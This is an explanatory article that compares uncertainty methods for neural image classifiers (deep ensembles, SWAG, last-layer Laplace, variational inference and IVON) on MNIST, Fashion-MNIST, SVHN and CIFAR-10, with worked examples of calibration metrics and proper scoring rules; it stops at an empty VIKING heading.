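# Comparing uncertainty methods for neural networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10

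## What do these comparisons measure, and on what data?

An image classifier takes the pixels of a picture and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. Given a handwritten digit, for example, it might return 0.93 for 4 and 0.06 for 9. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which compute these probabilities through many steps of simple arithmetic using adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network gives high probability to the right class on a large set of labelled examples. The class with the highest probability is usually right, but the probability itself is less reliable. Even a network that is nearly always right can assign 99% probability to many of its mistakes.

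Deep ensembles average the outputs of several separately trained networks. SWAG, last-layer Laplace and variational inference replace the single trained set of weights with a probability distribution over weights. A typical paper scores a handful of such methods on a few small image datasets. *VIKING* (Fadel, Roy and colleagues, 2025), for instance, compares six methods on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, and reports accuracy, confidence, negative log-likelihood and two kinds of calibration error.

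### From logits to probabilities

The last layer of a classifier produces one real number per class, the logit. Logits can be negative and have no fixed total, so they are not yet probabilities. The softmax function exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the logit for class $k$ and $K$ is the number of classes. For example, logits of 3, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and frog have exponentials of 20.09, 2.72 and 1, which give probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The prediction is "cat", and the confidence, meaning the probability of the predicted class, is 0.844. Doubling the logits to 6, 2 and 0 leaves the prediction unchanged but raises the confidence to 0.980. A network can therefore predict the right class with a badly wrong confidence, because the prediction depends only on which logit is largest, while the confidence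 also depends on how far apart the logits are.

Calibration is the agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. If a model is well calibrated, about 45 in 100 predictions made at 55% confidence are wrong, compared with 1 in 100 at 99%. This matters when someone acts on the confidence. For example, a rule that sends every image below 90% to a human reader would catch a picture of a dog misclassified at 55% confidence but miss one misclassified at 99%. *A Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification Techniques in Deep Learning* (Bench, Pfeffer and colleagues, 2025) gives much the same reason for wanting uncertainties from models that read pulse signals, since a clinician could then disregard the predictions most likely to be wrong.

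### One set of weights or many

We write $\theta$ for all the weights of a network and $\mathcal{D}$ for the training data. Ordinary training produces a single $\theta$, called a point estimate. Many other values of $\theta$ would fit $\mathcal{D}$ about as well, and some would classify a new image differently. Bayesian statistics has terms for describing these alternatives.

It starts from a *prior*, a probability distribution over weights chosen before seeing any data. Fadel and colleagues use the customary one, a bell curve centred on zero for every weight:

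$$p(\theta) = \mathcal{N}(\theta \mid 0, \alpha^{-1} I)$$

A larger $\alpha$ means a stronger presumption that weights are small. Bayes' rule then combines the prior with the data to give the *posterior*:

$$p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D}) = \frac{p(\mathcal{D} \mid \theta)\, p(\theta)}{p(\mathcal{D})}$$

The likelihood $p(\mathcal{D} \mid \theta)$ is the probability that a network with weights $\theta$ assigns to the training labels. Small weights that fit the labels well have a high posterior density. The denominator is an integral over all possible weights, which nobody can compute exactly for a network of useful size, so the practical methods are all approximations.

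The *point estimate* in this vocabulary is the peak of the posterior, called the maximum a posteriori or MAP estimate:

$$\theta_{\text{MAP}} = \arg\max_\theta \left[ \ln p(\mathcal{D} \mid \theta) + \ln p(\theta) \right]$$

Under the bell-curve prior, $\ln p(\theta)$ is $-\tfrac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ plus a constant. Maximising the sum therefore means minimising the usual training loss plus a penalty on the squared weights, and that penalty is the familiar trick called weight decay. Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, a benchmark for language models, obtain their MAP baseline in this way, by adding weight decay to ordinary fine-tuning. (In practice training finds a good local peak, not necessarily the highest one.)

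Finally, the *predictive distribution* uses the whole posterior instead of its peak. It averages the network's output over all weight settings, each counted in proportion to its posterior probability. In practice one draws $S$ settings and takes a plain average:

$$p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}) = \int p(y \mid x, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D})\, d\theta \;\approx\; \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} p(y \mid x, \theta_s)$$

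The predictive probability is the average of the softmax probabilities from different weight settings, not of the logits or weights, as David (2025) defines it in *Tubular Low-Rank Laplace Approximations for Bayesian Neural Networks*. If three settings give "cat" 0.98, 0.90 and 0.40, the predictive probability is 0.76. Averaging preserves confidence when the settings agree and lowers it when they disagree. The hope is that they disagree mostly on the images a single network would get wrong.

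### The four datasets

MNIST, which dates from 1998, consists of 28×28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits from 0 to 9. It combines older samples written by American census employees and high-school students. Current models classify nearly all of its test images correctly.

That was one reason for Fashion-MNIST. Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf (2017) took front-view product photographs from the online shop Zalando, shrank them to 28×28 pixels and converted them to greyscale. They kept MNIST's file format and its split into training and test images, so researchers can switch from MNIST by changing only the download address. The ten classes are T-shirt/top, trouser, pullover, dress, coat, sandals, shirt, sneaker, bag and ankle boots. Several look alike at that size. The best conventional classifier they tried on Fashion-MNIST, a support vector machine, classified 89.7% of the images correctly,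 compared with 97.3% on MNIST with the same settings.

SVHN (Street View House Numbers) contains over 600,000 digits from photographs of house numbers. Netzer, Wang and colleagues introduced it in *Reading Digits in Natural Images with Unsupervised Feature Learning* (2011). The version used for classification crops each digit and resizes it to 32×32 pixels in colour. The originals ranged from 9 to 403 pixels in height, so some crops are sharp and others are blurry. The dataset also includes 531,131 somewhat easier digits outside the standard training set, which a paper may or may not use. Netzer and colleagues estimated human accuracy on the test set at 98.0%. When a few of them read only digits that their best model had got wrong, they scored about 82% on the smallest (up to 25 pixels high) and 100% on those above 75 pixels.

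CIFAR-10 consists of 32×32 colour images in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. The test set has exactly 1,000 images of each class (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (Jordan, 2024) cites a human accuracy of 94%.

Performance on these images depends heavily on the network. Fadel and colleagues trained LeNet, a small early design, on the two greyscale datasets, and a small ResNet with about 220,000 weights on the two colour ones. *Bayes without Underfitting* (2024) used networks from the same two families. *Merging Models on the Fly Without Retraining* (2025) started from CLIP ViT-L/14, a large network already trained on captioned images, and fine-tuned a separate copy for each dataset, with strong but not record results.

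| | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | 60,000 | 60,000 | 73,257 | 50,000 |
| Test images | 10,000 | 10,000 | 26,032 | 10,000 |
| Small network, MAP (Fadel and colleagues) | 98.6% | 88.3% | 94.7% | 82.4% |
| Small network, MAP (*Bayes without Underfitting*) | 97.7% | 89.7% | 94.9% | 89.4% |
| Large pre-trained network (*Merging Models on the Fly Without Retraining*) | 99.8% | 95.3% | 97.9% | 99.1% |

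The two small-network rows differ by seven points in accuracy on CIFAR-10, although both are for a MAP-trained ResNet. Architecture details and training recipe can evidently change accuracy by more than most uncertainty methods do, so comparing scores from different papers is risky.

Judging by the last row, the datasets look nearly solved. On MNIST the large network makes about 20 mistakes in 10,000 images, and some of those will be images with wrong labels. Researchers still use the datasets, mostly because experiments on them take little compute. Xiao and colleagues attribute MNIST's popularity to its small size, which allows quick checks, and to the software libraries that include examples built on it. Jordan trained a network from scratch to 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 seconds on one A100, a data-centre graphics chip. Low compute matters more for uncertainty methods than for most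 research, because a fair comparison needs every method run on every dataset with several random seeds, and a deep ensemble needs several networks for each entry. Jordan reports that confirming a true improvement of 0.02 percentage points in mean CIFAR-10 accuracy takes an average of about 133 training runs, which is 11.1 hours with a standard five-minute recipe and 7.3 minutes with the fast one.

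Using a deliberately modest network also keeps CIFAR-10 hard enough to tell methods apart. Calibration is about how confidence relates to mistakes, so testing it requires mistakes. The small ResNet of Fadel and colleagues makes about 1,760 of them on CIFAR-10, compared with about 90 for the large network.

Researchers were still using these datasets in October 2026. *Training-Free Transformer Merging via Sequential Local Operator Alignment* (2026) includes all four among its 20 tasks, and *From the Drosophila Visual Connectome to General-Purpose Computer Vision* (2026) reports measures including accuracy, Brier score and expected calibration error on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

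### Five measures on ten predictions

Here are ten invented predictions from a three-class problem. The last two columns give each image's contribution to the negative log-likelihood and the Brier score.

| Image | Cat | Dog | Frog | True class | Confidence | Right? | −ln p(true) | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | cat | 0.98 | yes | 0.020 | 0.001 |
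| 2 | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.02 | dog | 0.96 | yes | 0.041 | 0.002 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.94 | frog | 0.94 | yes | 0.062 | 0.005 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | cat | 0.90 | yes | 0.105 | 0.017 |
| 5 | 0.92 | 0.06 | 0.02 | dog | 0.92 | no | 2.813 | 1.730 |
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.15 | dog | 0.75 | yes | 0.288 | 0.095 |
| 7 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | cat | 0.70 | yes | 0.357 | 0.140 |
| 8 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.65 | frog | 0.65 | yes | 0.431 | 0.185 |
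| 9 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.05 | dog | 0.55 | no | 0.916 | 0.665 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 | frog | 0.50 | yes | 0.693 | 0.380 |

**Accuracy** is the share of images whose predicted class $\hat{y}_i$ equals the true class $y_i$:

$$\text{Acc} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_i = y_i] = \frac{8}{10} = 0.80$$

**Negative log-likelihood (NLL)** looks only at the probability given to the true class:

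$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i(y_i) = \frac{5.726}{10} = 0.573$$

A lower score is better. Some papers report the same quantity with its sign reversed and call it expected log predictive density (ELPD), for which higher is better. Assigning a probability of one third to each class for every image would score $\ln 3 = 1.099$. Image 5, the confident mistake, contributes almost half of the total. Image 9 lowers accuracy by the same amount as image 5 but adds only a third as much to the total.

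The **Brier score** is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the label written as a 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(p_{ik} - \mathbf{1}[y_i = k]\right)^2 = \frac{3.221}{10} = 0.322$$

For image 5 the sum is $0.92^2 + 0.94^2 + 0.02^2 = 1.730$. No single image can cost more than 2, whereas the NLL has no ceiling. To see the difference, make image 5 worse: 0.9998 for cat and 0.0001 each for dog and frog. The NLL more than doubles, to 1.212. The Brier score creeps up to 0.349 and the accuracy stays where it was. (Some software divides the Brier score by the number of classes, so it pays to check the convention before comparing figures.)

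**Expected calibration error (ECE)** needs groups of predictions, because one prediction is either right or wrong and has no frequency. Sort the predictions into bins by confidence. In each bin $b$, holding $n_b$ predictions, take the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, and average the gaps with each bin weighted by its share of the images:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

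With bins of width 0.2, three contain anything:

| Confidence | Images | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 1–5 | 0.940 | 0.800 | 0.140 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 6–8 | 0.700 | 1.000 | 0.300 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 9–10 | 0.525 | 0.500 | 0.025 |

The ECE is $0.5 \times 0.140 + 0.3 \times 0.300 + 0.2 \times 0.025 = 0.165$. The toy classifier is overconfident in the top bin and underconfident in the middle one. Over all ten images, these errors nearly cancel, with a mean confidence of 0.785 and an accuracy of 0.80. The ECE therefore depends on the choice of bins, and a single bin containing all ten images would give an ECE of only 0.015.

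**Maximum calibration error (MCE)** is the largest gap in any bin:

$$\text{MCE} = \max_b \bigl|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\bigr| = 0.300$$

That figure depends on three images. If the network had misclassified image 7, the gap in that image's bin would have shrunk to 0.033. Published MCE values can also depend on bins with few images, which makes them vary a lot from run to run.

### Proper scoring rules

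A classifier's probabilities are useful when they match the real chances, so a good measure should give its best score to a classifier that reports the real chances. A measure with this property is a *proper scoring rule*. To state it exactly, let $q$ be the true probabilities of the classes for some image, let $p$ be the reported ones, and let $S(p, k)$ be the penalty for reporting $p$ when the label turns out to be $k$. The rule is proper if, for every $q$ and $p$,

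$$\sum_k q_k\, S(q, k) \;\le\; \sum_k q_k\, S(p, k)$$

and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when $p = q$.

NLL passes. Its expected penalty splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_k q_k \ln p_k = -\sum_k q_k \ln q_k + \sum_k q_k \ln\frac{q_k}{p_k}$$

If a model predicts class probabilities $p$ and the true probabilities are $q$, the expected log loss is the entropy of $q$, which does not depend on $p$, plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence of $p$ from $q$, which is never negative and is zero only when $p = q$. The expected Brier score is $\lVert p - q\rVert^2 + 1 - \lVert q\rVert^2$, which is also smallest only when $p = q$.

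Suppose an image is so blurred that 70% of images like it are cats and 30% are dogs. Predicting cat with probability 0.7 gives an expected NLL of 0.611 and an expected Brier score of 0.42. An overconfident prediction of 0.9 raises these to 0.765 and 0.50, and an underconfident prediction of 0.5 raises them to 0.693 and 0.50. Accuracy is the same at 0.7 and 0.9, since both predictions answer "cat" and are right 70% of the time.

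ECE is not a proper scoring rule. Suppose a classifier ignores the image, gives each of CIFAR-10's ten classes a probability of 0.1 and breaks the tie by always answering "airplane". Exactly a tenth of the test images are airplanes, so its accuracy and confidence are both 0.1 and its ECE is zero. Its NLL is $\ln 10 = 2.303$, against 0.536 for the MAP network of Fadel and colleagues, and its Brier score is 0.90. A classifier that reported the true probability for every image would normally have a worse ECE than this one, because in a finite test set the share of correct answers in each bin differs slightly from the stated confidence by chance.

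## How do the methods produce their probabilities?

A point estimate needs only one pass of the image through the network. The other methods approximate the predictive distribution by averaging predictions over different weight settings, which they obtain in different ways. A deep ensemble trains each setting from scratch. SWAG, last-layer Laplace and variational inference use a Gaussian around a single trained network. SWAG bases the Gaussian's width on the movement of the weights late in training, last-layer Laplace bases it on the curvature of the loss, and variational inference learns it during training.

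### Deep ensembles

Most papers build ensembles much as Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) proposed in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. Give each of $M$ networks its own random starting weights, train each on the whole training set in its own random order, and average the probabilities:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p(y \mid x, \theta_m)$$

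The recommended number of networks, $M$, is 5. A neural network's loss has many good minima, and training from different starting points leads to different ones. The trained networks therefore agree on most images but disagree on some of the hard ones.

Bagging, an older way to make the members differ, trains each member on a random resample of the training data. A resample of $N$ images misses any given image with probability $(1-1/N)^N \approx 0.37$, so each member sees only about 63% of the distinct images. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bagging made their ensembles worse. Their method also included optional adversarial training, which adds a copy of each image with its pixels shifted slightly in the direction that raises the loss. Later comparisons often leave this step out. Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues (2021), in *Laplace Redux*, and Fadel and colleagues each trained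 five MAP networks without it.

Training, storage and prediction all cost $M$ times as much as for one network, but there is almost nothing new to tune, and the members can train in parallel. An ensemble also has a Bayesian reading. Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025), in *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*, write it as an approximate posterior made of $M$ equally weighted spikes, one at each MAP solution. The spikes cover several peaks of the posterior but have no width. (One can also put a SWAG or Laplace Gaussian around each spike.)

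### Why averaging cannot hurt the average NLL

The NLL of an ensemble's averaged prediction is never above the mean NLL of its members. This is a case of Jensen's inequality, and the proof is short. For one image, let $a_m$ be the probability that member $m$ gives to the true class, and let $\bar a$ be the average of these. For any positive $u$, $\ln u \le u - 1$. Put $u = a_m/\bar a$ and average over the members:

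$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \ln\frac{a_m}{\bar a} \;\le\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \frac{a_m}{\bar a} - 1 = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad -\ln \bar a \;\le\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \left(-\ln a_m\right)$$

Averaging over the test images gives the result. The two sides are equal only if the members give the true class the same probability on every image, so the gain comes entirely from disagreement. Here are two networks on two images of a two-class problem:

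| | Network A | Network B | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of true class, image 1 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| Probability of true class, image 2 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| NLL | 0.857 | 0.857 | 0.598 |

The ensemble beats both members here, but the inequality guarantees only that it will beat their average. If network A gave the true class 0.90 on every image and network B gave it 0.10, the ensemble's NLL would be 0.693, which is better than the mean of 1.204 but much worse than network A's 0.105. In practice the members come from the same recipe and have similar NLLs, so an ensemble that beats the average usually beats each of them too. The bound is therefore a quick check on published tables. If an ensemble has a much higher NLL than single networks of the same kind, either its members came from a different recipe or the calculation went wrong.

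The same argument works for the Brier score, which is also convex in the probabilities, but not for accuracy. Suppose three networks give the true class probabilities of 0.51, 0.51 and 0.01 in a two-class problem. Two of the three are right, but their average is 0.34, so the ensemble is wrong. The largest entry of the averaged probabilities is never more than the average of the members' largest entries, so an ensemble's mean confidence is at most that of its members. This helps if the members are overconfident, but can make the ensemble underconfident if they are already well calibrated.

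The inequality also covers networks drawn from a SWAG or variational Gaussian, but it gives a weaker guarantee there because it compares the averaged prediction with the sampled networks, which can be much worse than the MAP network. If the Gaussian is too wide, averaging may recover only part of the performance lost by randomly perturbing the weights.

### SWAG

SWAG comes from Maddox, Garipov and colleagues (2019), in *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning*. It builds on stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training procedure, which adjusts the weights after each small batch of images. Normally the step size, or learning rate, shrinks towards the end so that the weights settle. SWAG keeps it constant and fairly high, and the weights keep wandering around a region of low loss. The method fits a Gaussian to where they go:

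1. Start from a trained network and continue SGD at a constant learning rate.
2. After each epoch (one pass through the training set), update a running average of the weights and another of the squared weights.
3. Store the difference between the current weights and their running average, keeping only the last $K$ of these difference vectors.

After $T$ epochs the centre of the Gaussian is the average of the visited weights, and the two running averages give a variance for each weight:

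$$\theta_{\text{SWA}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\theta_i, \qquad \Sigma_{\text{diag}} = \text{diag}\!\left(\overline{\theta^2} - \theta_{\text{SWA}}^2\right)$$

For example, a weight that takes the values 0.9, 1.1, 1.0 and 1.2 has mean 1.05 and mean square 1.115. Its variance is $1.115 - 1.05^2 = 0.0125$, so its standard deviation is about 0.11.

The diagonal part treats each weight as independent of the others. Suppose a second weight always equals 2 minus the first. Its variance is also 0.0125, but the two only ever move in opposite directions, and perhaps the network works well only when they do. The stored differences preserve such patterns. With $\hat D$ for the matrix that has them as columns, the second part of the covariance is

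$$\Sigma_{\text{low-rank}} = \frac{1}{K-1}\hat D \hat D^\top$$

and SWAG uses half the sum of the two parts. To draw a network, take one random number for each weight ($z_1$) and one for each stored column ($z_2$), all from a standard normal distribution, and compute

$$\tilde\theta = \theta_{\text{SWA}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt 2}\,\Sigma_{\text{diag}}^{1/2} z_1 + \frac{1}{\sqrt{2(K-1)}}\,\hat D z_2$$

The factor of one half is needed because both parts already contain each weight's variance. It also makes correlations about half as strong as in the trajectory. The two weights above had a correlation of −1, which would be about −0.5 in the SWAG samples.

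Maddox and colleagues argue from experiments that the spread of weights SGD visits resembles a posterior. There is also a theory under which it does, but they found that its assumptions fail for deep networks. For a network trained on CIFAR-100 (like CIFAR-10, but with 100 classes), they measured the loss along the main directions of the SWAG Gaussian and found that it rose slowly where the Gaussian was wide and quickly where it was narrow. They expected SWAG to underestimate the variance in most other directions, since the trajectory explores only a tiny part of the weight space.

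A larger learning rate widens the Gaussian because it makes the weights move further. This is a practical problem because Bayes' rule doesn't determine the right rate. Daxberger and colleagues searched between 0.001 and 0.1 and chose 0.01 for MNIST and 0.002 for CIFAR-10. Jordahn and colleagues chose the rate that gave the best ELPD on validation data.

Plain stochastic weight averaging (SWA) uses $\theta_{\text{SWA}}$ as a single network. SWAG averages probabilities instead of weights, and the results differ because networks are nonlinear. For example, if a two-class model's logit is a single weight that is 0 in one snapshot and 4 in another, averaging the weights gives a logit of 2 and a probability of 0.88, whereas averaging the probabilities gives $(0.50 + 0.98)/2 = 0.74$. SWA's advantage is that it needs only one pass per image.

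SWAG typically takes 30 passes per image, one for each sampled network. If the network uses batch normalisation, a common type of layer that rescales its inputs using averages collected during training, those averages do not fit the sampled weights. Each sample then needs new averages, which takes another pass over some of the training images (Maddox and colleagues used a tenth of them on ImageNet). Jordahn and colleagues avoided this by switching to a different kind of normalisation. SWAG also stores $K+2$ vectors, each as long as the list of weights, but they can be kept outside the graphics chip's memory.

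### Last-layer Laplace

The Laplace approximation leaves the trained network alone and works out how far each weight could move before the loss rises noticeably. Write $L(\theta)$ for the training loss including weight decay, so that $L(\theta) = -\ln p(\mathcal D\mid\theta) - \ln p(\theta)$. Up to a constant, this is minus the log of the posterior. Expand it to second order around the MAP weights:

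$$L(\theta) \approx L(\theta_{\text{MAP}}) + \tfrac12 (\theta-\theta_{\text{MAP}})^\top H\, (\theta-\theta_{\text{MAP}})$$

The first-order term vanishes because the slope is zero at a minimum. $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Taking the exponential of $-L$ turns the quadratic into a Gaussian:

$$p(\theta\mid\mathcal D) \approx \mathcal N\!\left(\theta \mid \theta_{\text{MAP}},\, H^{-1}\right)$$

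With a single weight, a curvature of 100 gives a standard deviation of 0.1 and a curvature of 4 gives 0.5. With many weights, the Hessian $H$ becomes too large to store. The LeNet of Fadel and colleagues has 44,426 weights, so $H$ has about 2 billion entries and takes about 8 gigabytes at four bytes per entry. They also train a ResNet with 21.8 million weights, for which $H$ would take about 1.9 petabytes.

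Last-layer Laplace avoids this by fixing everything except the final layer. The earlier layers turn an image into a list of features $\phi(x)$, and the final layer computes the logits as $W\phi(x)$. In the LeNet this layer has roughly 80 inputs and ten outputs, so the Hessian shrinks to about 800 by 800. Its formula is also simple:

$$H = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \phi_n\phi_n^\top \otimes \left(\text{diag}(p_n) - p_n p_n^\top\right) + \alpha I$$

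Here $p_n$ is the vector of predicted probabilities for training image $n$, $\alpha$ is the prior precision, and $\otimes$ multiplies each entry of the left matrix by the whole right matrix. The sum is a generalised Gauss–Newton matrix. For a whole network, this matrix leaves out the part of the Hessian that comes from the network's own curvature, which guarantees that no direction has a negative variance. In the last layer, the logits are linear in the weights, so that part is zero and the Gauss–Newton matrix is the exact Hessian of the data term.

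Larger last layers need a further approximation. *Laplace Redux* uses a Kronecker factorisation by default, which approximates the data part of $H$ by combining one matrix for the features with one for the classes. Keeping only the diagonal takes less computation but is less accurate. When Daxberger and colleagues applied the approximation to a small network on Fashion-MNIST, they measured a test NLL of 0.302 for the diagonal, 0.282 for the Kronecker version and 0.285 for the full matrix. The full matrix took twice as long at prediction time.

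$\alpha$ is the setting that needs the most care. For each class, a training image contributes curvature proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 but only 0.001 at 0.999. A network that fits its training images with near certainty therefore leaves little curvature, and the width of the Gaussian depends heavily on $\alpha$. A very large $\alpha$ reproduces the MAP prediction, and a very small one pushes the confidence towards chance. Users normally tune $\alpha$ after training. They either minimise validation NLL or maximise the marginal likelihood, which estimates how probable the training labels are under a given prior and requires no validation data. The tuned value usually differs from the weight decay used in training, so the centre and width of the Gaussian reflect different priors.

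### Why last-layer Laplace rarely changes the predicted class

A Gaussian over the last layer's weights implies a Gaussian over the logits. Its mean is the MAP network's logits, $\mu_k$, and we write $s_k^2$ for the variance of logit $k$. There are two ways to get from there to probabilities. One is to draw logits from the Gaussian, apply softmax and average. This is cheap because the features need computing only once. The other is the probit approximation, which replaces the logistic curve with a similar one that can be averaged exactly. In a two-class problem it gives

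$$p \approx \sigma\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{1 + \tfrac{\pi}{8}s^2}}\right)$$

where $\sigma(\cdot)$ is the logistic function, the two-class form of softmax. With more classes, the usual extension divides each logit $\mu_k$ by $\sqrt{1 + \tfrac{\pi}{8}s_k^2}$ and then applies softmax.

In the two-class formula, the denominator is at least 1, so dividing by it moves the probability towards one half without changing the logit's sign or the predicted class. With several classes, if the logits have equal variances, the division brings the probabilities closer together and keeps the classes in the same order. For example, the earlier logits of 3, 1 and 0 gave "cat" a probability of 0.844. If each logit has a variance of 4, the denominator is 1.60, the logits become 1.87, 0.62 and 0, and the probability of "cat" falls to 0.694. This is in effect temperature scaling with a separate temperature for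 each image, which is higher when the image's features look unlike those of the training images.

The predicted class changes only if the top logits are close and their variances differ. For example, a top logit of 3.0 with variance 4 shrinks to 1.87, while a runner-up of 2.8 with variance 1 shrinks only to 2.37 and becomes the largest. This is uncommon with the Kronecker version on balanced datasets, because the variance of each logit is a number that depends on the image times a number that depends on the class, and the class numbers tend to be similar if the classes are equally common and about equally hard.

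The method can therefore correct overconfidence but cannot make an underconfident network more confident, and its accuracy should stay very close to that of the underlying MAP network. Daxberger and colleagues found that it did on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. If last-layer Laplace and MAP differ by several points of accuracy in a table, the two rows most likely started from different trained networks.

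When Daxberger and colleagues applied the Laplace approximation after training, they usually found that a Gaussian over only the last layer's weights did better than one over all the weights, and they attributed this to underfitting. *Bayes without Underfitting* explains the underfitting by analysing a Laplace approximation over all the weights of a network whose outputs have been made linear in those weights. It proves that the sampled networks give different predictions even on the training images. Averaging these predictions therefore gives a worse fit to labels that the MAP network had fitted well.

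### Variational inference

Variational inference chooses a family of distributions $q(\theta)$, usually Gaussians, and searches for the member closest to the posterior. Nobody can compute the distance to the posterior directly, because the posterior contains the intractable $p(\mathcal D)$. The way round this is an exact identity:

$$\ln p(\mathcal D) = \underbrace{\mathbb E_{q}\left[\ln p(\mathcal D\mid\theta)\right] - \text{KL}\left(q(\theta)\,\|\,p(\theta)\right)}_{\text{ELBO}} + \text{KL}\left(q(\theta)\,\|\,p(\theta\mid\mathcal D)\right)$$

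The last term is never negative, so the first two terms together are a lower bound on the log probability of the data, called the evidence lower bound (ELBO). The left-hand side does not depend on $q$, so changing $q$ to raise the ELBO lowers the last term by the same amount, which brings $q$ closer to the posterior.

The first term of the ELBO measures how well networks drawn from $q$ fit the training labels. On its own it would shrink $q$ to a spike at the best-fitting weights. The second is a penalty for moving $q$ away from the prior. For one weight with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, under a prior with precision $\alpha$, it equals

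$$\tfrac12\left(\alpha\sigma^2 + \alpha m^2 - 1 - \ln(\alpha\sigma^2)\right)$$

The logarithm makes narrow distributions expensive. The $m^2$ part is ordinary weight decay.

Bayes by Backprop, which Charles Blundell and three colleagues published in 2015, trains $m$ and $\sigma$ by gradient descent. At each step it draws a standard normal number $\varepsilon$ for every weight and sets $\theta = m + \sigma\varepsilon$. It then runs a batch of images through the network with those weights and computes the gradient $g$ of the loss with respect to $\theta$ as usual. The derivative of $\theta$ is 1 with respect to $m$ and $\varepsilon$ with respect to $\sigma$, so the data term has gradient $g$ for the mean and $g\varepsilon$ for the standard deviation. The method adds the gradients of the KL term to these and updates $m$ and $\sigma$.

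The method doubles the number of quantities to learn, and the random draws make the gradients noisy. In *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024) describe how such methods fell so far behind as networks grew that some researchers doubted variational training could give both good accuracy and good uncertainty estimates.

### What the mean-field assumption leaves out

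Bayes by Backprop normally uses a *mean-field* Gaussian, in which every weight varies independently, because a full covariance matrix, like the full Hessian, is too large to store. Independence fits neural networks badly. In the tiny network $f(x) = w_1\,\text{ReLU}(w_2 x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, an input of 1 gives an output of 1 when both weights are 1, but also when they are 2 and 0.5, or 0.5 and 2. A good posterior would spread along the curve $w_1 w_2 = 1$, which contains all three pairs. Independent draws that cover these pairs can also produce 2 and 2, where the output is 4.

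When weights can trade off against each other, a mean-field Gaussian is either so narrow that it captures almost none of the real uncertainty or so wide that it produces many networks that no longer fit the training data. Large networks have an enormous number of these trade-offs.

### IVON

IVON, the optimiser that Shen and colleagues introduced, keeps the mean-field Gaussian and changes how training finds it. For each weight it stores a mean $m$ and a running estimate $h$ of the curvature of the average loss. The standard deviation follows from the curvature:

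$$\sigma = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\lambda\,(h + \delta)}}$$

Here $\delta$ is the weight decay and $\lambda$ is normally the number of training images $N$. This is very close to a diagonal Laplace approximation, since $\lambda h$ is the curvature from the data and $\lambda\delta$ acts as the prior precision. Unlike Laplace, IVON updates the width throughout training and measures the curvature at randomly perturbed weights, so the width also affects the final mean.

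Each step draws weights $\theta$ from the current Gaussian, computes the gradient $\hat g$ there, and estimates the curvature as

$$\hat h = \hat g\cdot\frac{\theta - m}{\sigma^2}$$

To see why this works, suppose the loss in one weight is $\tfrac12 c(\theta - a)^2$. The gradient is $c(\theta - a)$, and its product with $\theta - m$ averages to $c\sigma^2$ over many draws of $\theta$, so dividing by $\sigma^2$ gives the curvature $c$. A single estimate is very noisy and may be negative, so IVON averages over thousands of steps and adds a correction that keeps $h+\delta$ positive. It then moves the mean by the smoothed gradient divided by $h+\delta$, so it takes smaller steps where the loss curves more sharply.

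IVON needs only the gradient that training already computes. Shen and colleagues report nearly the same running time as the widely used optimiser Adam, and they often use only one random draw per step. Learning rate and weight decay work as in ordinary training, but IVON also needs a starting value for $h$, typically between 0.01 and 1. This can destabilise training if it is too small and hurt performance if it is too large. *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization* (2026) uses IVON to get uncertainties from networks that learn from examples in their input.

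A user can run the network once at the mean weights or average its predictions over sampled weights. Shen and colleagues tried both with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. Averaging over 64 samples instead of using the mean weights raised accuracy only from 74.5% to 75.1% but cut NLL from 1.284 to 0.912. Most of the improvement in the probabilities therefore came from averaging, which requires 64 passes per image.

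IVON may learn little about individual weights. Fadel and colleagues found that the variances it learned on CIFAR-10 were nearly identical across the network. That could happen if $h$ were much smaller than $\delta$ for most weights, since the formula would then give them all the same $\sigma$.

### VIKING

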